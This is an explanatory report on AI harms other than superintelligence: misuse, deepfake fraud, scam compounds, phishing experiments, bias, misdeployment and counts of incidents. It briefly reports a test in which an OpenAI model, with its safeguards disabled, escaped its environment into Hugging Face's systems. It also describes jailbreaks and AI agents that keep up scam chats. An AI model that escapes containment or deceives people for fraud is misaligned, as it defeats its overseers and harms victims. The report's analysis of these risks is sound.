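# Misuse, data theft and bias: the risks of AI that do not depend on superintelligence

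## What the systems are, who is involved and what the sceptics doubt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people once thought required a human mind, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a computer program. Much of the public argument about its dangers concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Many well-informed people do not expect superintelligence, or not soon enough to plan for it. This report covers the risks of AI that should worry them anyway.

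The risks considered here are misuse (roughly, people turning AI to harmful ends), the theft and leakage of data, unfair bias in automated decisions, and organisations using AI systems for work they are not suited to. Harms of this kind have already occurred with machines no more capable than a person. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call in which criminals used AI to fake the faces and voices of colleagues. In March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. For several years the Dutch tax authority screened applications for childcare benefit with a scoring system that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

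### General-purpose models and predictive systems

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists some of the technologies called AI: programs that calculate the shape of a protein, chess and Go players, machine translation, transcription, software that matches photographs of the same person, and chatbots. She objects that these are separate technologies and that lumping them together is part of a marketing pitch. Marketing aside, the distinction matters in practice because a criminal who fakes a voice and a welfare office that scores its claimants are using different systems, which go wrong in different ways. Two kinds of system account for most of the harms discussed here.

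A general-purpose model can do many tasks that nobody built it specifically to do, such as drafting a letter, translating it, writing code and describing a photograph. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. They begin with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number, known as a weight or parameter. For a language model, the developer has the network predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text from the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer to the actual word. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights embody patterns in the text, such as grammar, facts and the style of a particular kind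 of writer. The report gives the example of a model that has seen enough 19th-century romantic English poetry to recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them. A fraudster can use the same ability to imitate messages from a bank.

A system learns its patterns from examples called training data. After this first stage, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so the developer trains it further, typically on sample requests with good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers also use this later stage, called post-training, to try to make the model decline dangerous requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Building a leading system from scratch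 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why few developers build such models and a great many businesses rent them.

People increasingly run these models as agents, meaning that the model works in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, the model writes out an action (open this web page, run this command), and the program carries it out and returns the result. The loop continues until the job is finished or something stops it. A person using a plain chatbot reads the answer and decides what to do about it, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time anyone sees its mistake. Bengio and colleagues count this as a risk in itself, since it leaves people less chance to step in before the harm occurs.

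Where a model runs affects both privacy and control over misuse. A hosted model stays on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The operator can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair safeguards quickly, but it also receives whatever users type, including any sensitive information. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both Chinese. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep its patients' records in the building, but a fraudster can also run one with no operator watching for abuse. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

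Predictive systems are older and narrower. The developer gathers past cases with recorded outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, or benefit claims that investigators did or did not find fraudulent. An algorithm works out which features of a case (income, address, a late form) tended to accompany which outcome. For each new case, the system then returns a score, such as a 12 per cent chance of fraud. Somebody has to choose the score above which the office investigates, and that is a policy decision even if it is entered as a software setting. Such a system can be as simple as a table of points and needs no understanding of language. Its scores are only as reliable as the records. If investigators used to look harder at some neighbourhoods than at others, the records will contain more fraud from those neighbourhoods whether or not more of it took place there.

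The two kinds overlap. An employer who pastes 200 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best ten is using a general-purpose model as a predictive system, usually without the testing that a purpose-built one might have had.

### Developers, deployers and users

Suppose a software company builds a fraud score from past benefit claims, a city's welfare office buys it to decide which claims to investigate, and a caseworker looks up the scores. The company is the developer because it built the system, the office is the deployer because it put the system into use, and the caseworker is the user because they operate it. The claimant has none of these roles but can be harmed by an error.

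Separating the roles helps in finding where something went wrong, which can be in all three places at once. The company may have trained the score on claims from another country. The office may have bought a score meant for housing aid and applied it to disability payments. Even if the score was reasonable, the caseworker may have stopped thinking about it. This is automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

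One party can also hold several roles. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model is both its deployer and its user. OpenAI held all three roles in July 2026, when it put a model through a hacking test and the model got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models. News reports described the model as going "rogue". Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, points out in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that OpenAI had first disabled the safeguards against this behaviour and had instructed the model to pursue advanced attacks. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay for the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, object that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They are right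 at least about the roles, because OpenAI built the model, chose the purpose and ran the test.

### What superintelligence means, and how capable AI is now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every living chess player but can do nothing else does not meet this definition, because it excels in only one domain. A system as good as a competent professional at everything would change the world a good deal, but it would not be a superintelligence either, because it would not far outdo people.

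Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something less demanding than superintelligence, but the term has no settled usage. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote the phrase in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", alongside Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no pithy definition. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump, at the United Nations in September 2026, proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement name for advanced AI in general. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean systems on sale today. This report uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense.

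Today's AI does not meet that definition, but it is very capable. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at the end of 2025, reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians, and answered PhD-level science questions as well as experts in the subject. They also found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have since improved a great deal, and now often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

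Some of the plainest statements of this come from people who doubt the grander forecasts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) treats AI as a "normal technology" unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor introduced the phrase, counts even electricity and the internet as normal. In a later note, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. He adds that these companies still need their engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear.

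Ability in one area is a poor guide to ability in another, which makes it hard to judge how far present systems are from Bostrom's threshold. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task do not show that a system has broad ability, and that odd blunders do not by themselves show that it lacks it. A gold-medal score on Olympiad mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model could run a welfare office. So too, a chatbot that fails to count the objects in a picture may still be able to help somebody commit fraud.

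### Three different doubts

People who call themselves sceptics about superintelligence may mean that the concept is incoherent, that superintelligence is far off, or that attention to it serves AI companies. A person can hold any one of these views without the others, though people often hold more than one.

Kaplan thinks the concept of superintelligence is defective. In the same Persuasion essay, from July 2026, he argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and not a quantity that could be used to rank people and machines together. He concludes that no test could tell a superintelligent system from a current one, so a treaty banning superintelligence would have no definite object. Someone with this doubt cannot say when superintelligence will arrive, but may still think highly of machines' abilities. New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of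 the future* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, who think AGI is a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. In their title, they recommend "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead.

The more familiar doubt is about timing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key technical innovations are still needed. This assumes that the concept makes sense, at least enough to say that we are a long way from it. Events can also undermine this doubt more than the others, and those of 2026 have weakened it. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027 because AI is already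 speeding up AI research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes about the limits of responsible scepticism and warns against dismissing that outlook as the ramblings of charlatans, given how many well-informed people take it seriously. Newport may still turn out to be right, but deciding what to worry about should not depend on that, and Newport expects "cyber mayhem" in the near future in any case.

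Doubting that superintelligence will come soon is different from doubting that AI will wipe out humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous". Someone could agree with him and still expect superintelligence by the end of the decade, if they thought it would be controllable or harmless.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan questions whose interests the industry's claims about AI serve. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, a conference paper from October, Green (2026) expressly declines to assess whether those claims are scientifically valid and asks instead what they accomplish. Green argues that they lead to "entrenchment", in which power and money gather in the AI industry, AI spreads quickly through other sectors, and the public loses its say over the direction. This criticism would still apply if superintelligence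 arrived next year, because a forecast can be true and also convenient for the people who make it.

A related charge is that attention to superintelligence crowds out attention to harms already under way. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that it obscures questions such as algorithmic bias, worker displacement and corporate accountability. The *International AI Safety Report* gives this charge partial support at best. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, saying they meant to complement other bodies, including a United Nations panel, that look at the broader concerns. But the new edition still covers scams and cyberattacks.

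## How misuse and misdeployment are defined and counted

Developers, deployers and users of an AI system, as well as outsiders who attack it, can cause harm intentionally or unintentionally. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI harms by who was involved and what they intended.

Hoffmann worked from cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that relies on press reports. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents in which an AI system had led to harm or nearly done so. CSET researchers went through more than 200 of these and traced the events between the system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns. These cases were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then tried the six categories on a new random sample of 200 incidents.

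### The six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Where the intent or the error lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful use, and the user generally shares the aim | An app that undresses people in photographs |
| Misuse | The user intends harm and the developer does not | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker intends harm; the developer and deployer do not | Tampering that makes a car's autopilot veer into oncoming traffic (so far only in experiments) |
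| AI failures | Nobody intends harm; the system errs, breaks down, gets worse or gives biased results | A formula that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas |
| Failures of human oversight | Nobody intends harm; the person who should catch the system's mistake does not | Reviewers who went along with absurd results from voice-matching software |
| Integration harm | Nobody intends harm and the system works, but its setting is wrong for it | Scheduling software that suited a café chain's budget and gave its staff erratic hours |

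The user intends harm in both harm by design and misuse, but the developer intends it only in harm by design. Hoffmann separates the two because the remedy depends on who has the bad intention. A government can ban an app whose only purpose is harmful, but it can hardly ban email-writing software because some customers are fraudsters. The term "harm by design" does not always imply wrongdoing, since it covers weapons that an army may lawfully use against enemy combatants as well as shopping sites accused of rigging their search results in favour of their own brands.

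People can misuse search engines as well as chatbots. Antisemitic groups once tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers". No such product exists, so anyone who searched Google's images for the phrase found the ovens. The search algorithm worked as intended, matching the words of a query with the words beside a picture.

In an attack, somebody targets the system itself to extract information, corrupt its behaviour or stop it running. Most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and hurt nobody. The main exception is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past the developer's safeguards. A jailbreak is often a step towards misuse. For example, a fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to make it write scam emails has attacked it and then misused it.

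The unintentional mechanisms also overlap. The testing organisation ETS used voice-matching software to catch people who sat an English test on behalf of applicants for British visas. The software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings, from which ETS should have realised that something was wrong with it. ETS's reviewers nevertheless judged more than half of the flagged tests invalid, so both the software and the human checks failed, and the British government went on to cancel thousands of visas. At the café chain Starbucks, the scheduling software worked as the company wanted, allocating shifts according to predicted demand at each shop, but staff still got short notice and hours that varied dramatically from week to week.

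### Other meanings of "misuse"

Under the European Union's AI Act, misuse does not require bad intent. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider (roughly, the developer) intends, including the setting and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The welfare office that applied a housing-aid score to disability payments may have misused it in this sense, although everyone involved meant well.

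These definitions are hard to apply to thousands of news reports, so *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) turns them into a coding rule. The coder first states the system's intended purpose in one clause, then looks only at the use that led to the harm. If someone was using the system for its evident purpose, the harm is "within purpose", even if it came from an error, a bias or a bad design. If they were using it for something else, the harm is misuse, including when the system worked perfectly but they used it for a harmful end. The coder also records whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party. The rule does not consider whether anyone could have foreseen the misuse, which the team regards as a question for lawyers.

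The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 groups risks into "malicious use", malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers any use of AI by someone who intends harm, whether with a tool built for the purpose or an ordinary chatbot. It therefore includes most of what Hoffmann divides between harm by design and misuse.

In an older sense, "misuse" comes from research on pilots and other people who work with automatic equipment. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), used it for relying on automation too much, as when an operator stops checking an instrument because it has always been right before. They used "disuse" for relying on automation too little, often after a run of false alarms. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the machine. Misuse in this sense involves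 no ill intent, and Hoffmann would classify the result as a failure of human oversight.

The broadest definition comes from a business school paper, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025), which counts the use of AI for any unintended, unethical or malicious purpose as misuse. This includes fake videos and jailbreaks, but also "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. The definition therefore puts an accountant who pastes a spreadsheet into an unapproved chatbot in the same category as a blackmailer who uses AI.

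From here on, misuse means using an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intentions. This is close to Hoffmann's sense and narrower than the legal meaning. The definition is useful because it separates people who want to hurt somebody from people who made a mistake, and the two groups need quite different treatment.

### What "misdeployment" means

"Misdeployment" has no settled definition, but several writers have described parts of the idea. One part is integration harm, in which a system that works properly is used in the wrong setting. This does not cover a system that is not good enough for the job, such as a transcription tool that invents sentences in a patient's record.

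*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) is the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco. François, Péran and colleagues use "inappropriate deployments" for harm from putting immature systems into use, or from a system's shortcomings when somebody has misunderstood or miscommunicated what it can do. No one has abused the system in these cases, and they hold both its builder and its user responsible. In their view, the debate about openly available models has focused on people with bad intentions and has often overlooked inappropriate deployment, casual abuse and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which together make up many of the most pressing risks.

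In what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse", a manager decides to automate the work, perhaps months before any operator uses the equipment, and the operator has to live with the result. Misdeployment, then, is putting a system into use, without intent to harm, where it does not fit or is not good enough.

This makes misdeployment a decision, whereas an AI failure is an event. Misdeployment often leads to failure, because a system tends to fail when an office gives it work beyond its abilities. But a well-tested system that makes a rare mistake in a suitable job has failed without being misdeployed. Human error is also distinct from misdeployment. A tired caseworker who accepts one bad score has made a mistake. But if the office expects caseworkers to check 200 scores an hour, any caseworker will miss bad ones, and the deployment is at fault.

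### Some hard cases

An app built to undress people in photographs is harm by design, and a customer who uses it on a classmate is using it as intended. Under the rule of Allmendinger and colleagues, the harm would be "within purpose", although a separate label in the same study puts intimate fakes under "malicious actors and misuse". If the customer had instead prompted a general-purpose image generator to produce the same picture, against its developer's rules, that would be misuse. Both categories apply if the app's maker built it on somebody else's open-weight model, because the app is harm by design and its maker has misused the underlying model. The victim sees only the picture, and anyone classifying the case afterwards usually has only that too, so they may not be able to tell which category applies.

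A phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, is misuse under any definition based on the user's intention, but a chatbot's operator may not recognise it. Suppose a fraudster asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, then for a translation into Portuguese, then for the code of a simple login page. Honest people make each of these requests every day, and the operator does not know what this user intends. François and colleagues point out that a user's intent is often difficult to discern and may change along the way. Hoffmann adds that safeguards strict enough to stop a model writing phishing emails will probably stop it writing other emails too.

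Suppose a police force buys facial recognition software, follows the manual exactly, and identifies everyone at a peaceful protest. If the seller advertised the product for monitoring crowds, this is not misuse in Hoffmann's sense or under the AI Act. It may be harm by design, but that depends on whether identifying protesters is a harmful purpose, and the police and the protesters disagree about that. Hoffmann lists some law enforcement tools under harm by design and accepts that a society may judge the harm necessary. The case shows a weakness in any definition tied to the developer's intentions. Under such a definition, a use is misuse only if it departs from what the maker had in mind, whether or not the use was right, so a seller can make misuse of its product rare by describing the purpose broadly.

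A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay is misusing it in the ordinary sense. Hoffmann sets this case aside because the pupil does not intend to harm anyone and the most likely harm is to the pupil's own learning. Under the AI Act, much depends on how the developer presents the product. If the advertisements promise help with homework, the pupil has broken the school's rules but has not departed from the system's purpose. By Parasuraman and Riley's definition, it is misuse if the pupil relies on the answer without checking it, even if the school allows chatbots.

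The last case is a deployer who ignores warnings. A welfare office starts using a fraud score, and its own caseworkers report that the score keeps flagging people who have done nothing wrong, but the office continues to use it for two years. Nobody there wants to hurt claimants, so this begins as misdeployment. It is harder to say whether it has become misuse by the end of the two years.

### Where intent is a matter of degree

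Hoffmann admits that dividing harm into intentional and unintentional is too simple. Some harms are unforeseeable accidents and others are deliberate. Organisations that never considered the consequences (negligence) or disregarded harm they could easily have foreseen (recklessness) fall in between. One might also add organisations that know exactly what the harm will be and consider it acceptable.

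The same deployment can move along this scale without any change to the software. When Starbucks launched its scheduling system, the company may not have considered how the shifts would affect its staff. Hoffmann calls the result integration harm because the company is unlikely to have wanted to cause hardship, which seems fair. But a company that receives complaints about such a system for months and leaves it running has chosen to accept the hardship, even if hardship is still not its aim. The harm then begins to look close to harm by design.

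Outsiders can rarely tell how far along the scale a case lies, because the evidence is in the company's internal messages and meetings. Hoffmann therefore treats cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable, but it means that the total for unintentional harm includes some cases in which nobody outside the company knows what anyone intended.

### Three counts and three answers

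In the random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, by far the largest group. Another 48 involved someone who apparently meant harm, but there was too little information to tell misuse from harm by design. An incident can involve several mechanisms, so the numbers do not add up to 200. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. Hoffmann takes the 89 failures as a sign that organisations keep giving AI systems work that the systems cannot yet do reliably. If so, many of them are also misdeployments, though the count does not show how many a competent trial would have prevented.

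Huwyler drew on the same database and got a very different result. Of 133 incidents reported between the end of May and mid-November 2025, 81 were misuse (61 per cent) and 36 were unreliable outputs (27 per cent). Much of the difference must come from Huwyler's definition, which is much wider than Hoffmann's, and some may come from the period, when tools for generating text, voices and video were spreading quickly. In one passage, Huwyler names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but the published figures leave only nine cases for bias and several other categories together. Huwyler suggests that the low number for bias reflects what companies choose to make public.

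The largest count is by Allmendinger and colleagues, who combined three public collections of incidents. Two are curated repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the third is the OECD's automated monitor of news reports. After removing duplicates and reports in which no harm had occurred, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read and labelled the records, giving a supporting quotation for each label. In a check of 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

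In this collection, 43 per cent of incidents (3,828) fall under "malicious actors and misuse". That figure is based on the label for the kind of risk, not the team's rule about intended purpose, so it includes harm by design, such as undressing apps, along with propaganda, mass surveillance and weapons. It is best read as the share of incidents in which a person deliberately used AI to do harm. In 1,706 of these incidents, no company or other organisation behind the system is recorded. Hoffmann's 48 undecided cases show the same problem on a smaller scale, because people may never find out whose AI was used in a crime.

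Whether misuse or misdeployment is more common depends on the definition and on the collection being counted. Deliberate harm and honest failure are both common in all the counts, so a policy that dealt with only one of them would not address a large part of the recorded harm.

### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues also asked whether the companies involved had publicly warned of the risks. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. The team collected 18,229 filings from 328 such companies and sorted their warnings into the same 24 risk types they had used for the incidents. They then compared each incident with the warnings in force when it began and with the company's next filing.

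This was possible for 1,901 incidents. In 950 of them, about half, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Two incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned of harmful content in its filings. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet had not warned of damage to the supply of public information.

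Disclosure depends heavily on who bears the loss. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Fraud fell in between, with 42 per cent of incidents undisclosed. In most of the undisclosed fraud cases, a user or an outsider had misused the company's system, for example to run fake advertisements on Facebook, and the victims of the scam bore the loss. The team's explanation is that companies disclose a harm once it threatens to cost them money. This fits the figures, although the team saw only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

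The finding that half of the incidents were undisclosed depends on how closely a warning must match the incident. If a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure, only 26 per cent would remain undisclosed. On the stricter test, the undisclosed share fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. A missing warning does not show that a company broke the law, since a large company may reasonably think one incident too small to matter to its investors. The matched incidents are also not representative of the whole collection. Five companies account for 76 per cent of them, and malicious use makes up 8 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent of the whole collection.

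### Why the counts are not rates

To measure how risky AI is, one would need to divide the number of harmful uses by the total number of uses, but nobody has a reliable figure for either. Incident databases contain only the harmful uses that a journalist heard about, thought worth reporting and connected with AI. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may be reporting more of the incidents that occur.

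Even the number of incidents depends on the rules used to count them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts the OECD monitor at over 17,000 incidents, but Allmendinger and colleagues, after screening and merging, were left with 6,129 that the curated databases did not already hold. A single entry can cover a faulty check that makes thousands of people lose their visas, or just one fake photograph.

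Press coverage also favours some harms over others. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many cases that are striking or connected with a current public argument, so misuse of generative AI is probably over-represented and integration harm under-represented. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that large companies from the English-speaking world appear too often, and that harms to less visible communities probably go unrecorded. The figures for misuse are not necessarily too high in absolute terms, because a phishing email that a chatbot wrote looks much like one that a person wrote, and most victims have no reason to tell a reporter about the difference.

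Some harms are never counted as incidents because they have no specific date or victim. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, the effect on education when pupils rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. To look for harms that formal records miss, Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They found about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. These include complaints about employers who adopted AI too early and grief over discontinued companion chatbots, and newspapers would not report most such cases individually.

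Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and the collected posts mix things that happened with things people fear. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the filter had accepted did not belong, although a later stage was meant to remove such mistakes. The posts are useful for noticing a kind of harm early, but they are no better than the databases for measuring how common it is.

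### What experts expect

Another approach is to ask specialists to estimate the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so that they can change their minds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses.

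The experts rated five risks as most severe if governments and companies take no new measures: AI with dangerous capabilities, competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Weapons and cyberattacks are deliberate by definition, but false information here means errors that nobody planned, and a dangerous capability could do harm through misuse, an accident or a system that pursues the wrong goal. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent, or 12 per cent if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

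I would not rely on these percentages, and neither do the researchers, who describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The scale also puts very different outcomes at the same level of severity, so two experts may have given the same number while imagining different disasters. Even the order of the top five means little, because their average scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

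The survey and the incident counts can be compared because both use the same list of 24 risks. The experts placed the concentration of power among the five most severe, and nearly a quarter of them named it as one of their three greatest concerns, but it accounts for only 40 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with company filings. The experts may be too worried, but the databases would contain few such cases even if the concern were justified, because power tends to shift gradually, without an accident for newspapers to report.

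## Fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes

Fraud is better documented than most other misuse of AI, because victims lose a specific amount of money and sometimes report the loss. Most of the schemes are old, such as fake invoices and romance scams, but software now does part of the work.

### What AI changes in a scam

Scammers can use language models to tailor messages to their victims. A program can search the web for an email address and collect the pages it finds, and a language model can summarize them in a short profile of the owner, then write a message to fit. This works just as well when the scammer does not speak the victim's language, so clumsy spelling, for years the standard warning sign, is no longer much help in spotting scams.

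A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, recording or video of a person made with AI. Voice-cloning software has learned from many speakers how voices differ, so it needs only a short sample of a new voice to read any text aloud in that voice. Face-swapping software follows the scammer's expressions frame by frame and redraws them on somebody else's face, fast enough for a live call. Criminals used such tools against a company in the Arup case, but the tools also work on families. In a "distress" scam, the caller sounds like a grandchild or other relative in an emergency. American victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

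Deepfakes can also get past identity checks. A bank that opens accounts online may ask for a photograph of a passport and a short video of the applicant's face, and a criminal can fake both. Employers who interview by video have a similar problem. The FBI describes applicants whose lips do not quite match their voices, or who can be heard coughing but do not appear to cough on screen. They generally want access to the company's private network more than the salary.

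A chatbot can keep up far more conversations than a person can. Criminals running investment scams use chatbots to produce thousands of chats, and each target sees a different one.

### Inside the scam compounds

Some of the best evidence of how criminals combine these tools comes from Southeast Asia's scam compounds, where crime syndicates force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, and the others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The study covers romance-baiting, a scam in which a worker sends a "wrong number" text or sets up a dating profile, then spends weeks or months winning the trust of whoever answers. A senior colleague then takes over and talks the victim into a fake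 cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of staff worked on the opening messages and the courtship.

The team began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers typically paste the victim's messages into the chatbot, ask for a reply or translation in a suitable tone (such as "upper-class professional"), and paste the result back into the chat. If the victim insists on a video call, the worker keeps it short and uses face-swapping software.

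The team heard of no compound that had fully automated the courtship, though some syndicates had automated their greetings and some were testing systems that let one worker answer several victims at once. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. They also considered the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, too important to leave to software. Trafficked labour may not remain cheaper for long, because models have been getting cheaper and police raids make it riskier to hold captive workers in one building.

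Software may already be able to handle the courtship in a romance scam. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week, believing that both were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made small typing errors and waited a few minutes before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent (ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent (four people) for the human.

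The volunteers were all connected to one university, the AI and human partners recommended different apps, and the human partners lacked the months of practice a real scammer has. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI outdoes a professional scammer, but better evidence that it can keep up a convincing friendship for a week. The models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

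### What an approach costs

Suppose each successful scam brings in $1,000 and each approach to a new person costs $5, mostly in labour. The scammer breaks even if one approach in 200 succeeds. If software cuts the cost of each approach to 5 cents, the scammer breaks even with one success in 20,000.

If a scam fools one person in 5,000, the scammer spends $25,000 to make $1,000 at the old cost, but only $250 at the new cost. The scam is now profitable even though the message is no more persuasive. Scammers should therefore start targeting people they used to ignore, such as those with little money and speakers of smaller languages.

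The example understates the scammer's costs, because only the first message costs 5 cents. Somebody has to deal with the people who reply, and the syndicate must launder the money and buy identities for its social media profiles, which the insiders priced at $70 to $100 each. If these other costs average $1 per approach, the scam needs a success rate of at least 0.1 per cent even if the messages are free. That is a fifth of the original figure, but these other costs help to explain why syndicates with excellent software continue to hold thousands of people captive.

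### Experiments with phishing emails

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on phishing fairly directly, by sending people harmless emails and counting who clicks on the link. Most recent work concerns spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails with some human help. If the groups were about equal, each had about 25 people, so the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The gap between the control group and the rest is too large to be luck, but the study could have missed a real difference between AI and human experts.

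A much larger experiment found a difference. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used 7,741 email addresses at a university, as part of its security training. For each recipient of a tailored email, a program searched the web for the person's email address and kept the first five results. Small open-weight models then wrote a profile and an email to match. A researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

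| Type of email | Emails sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

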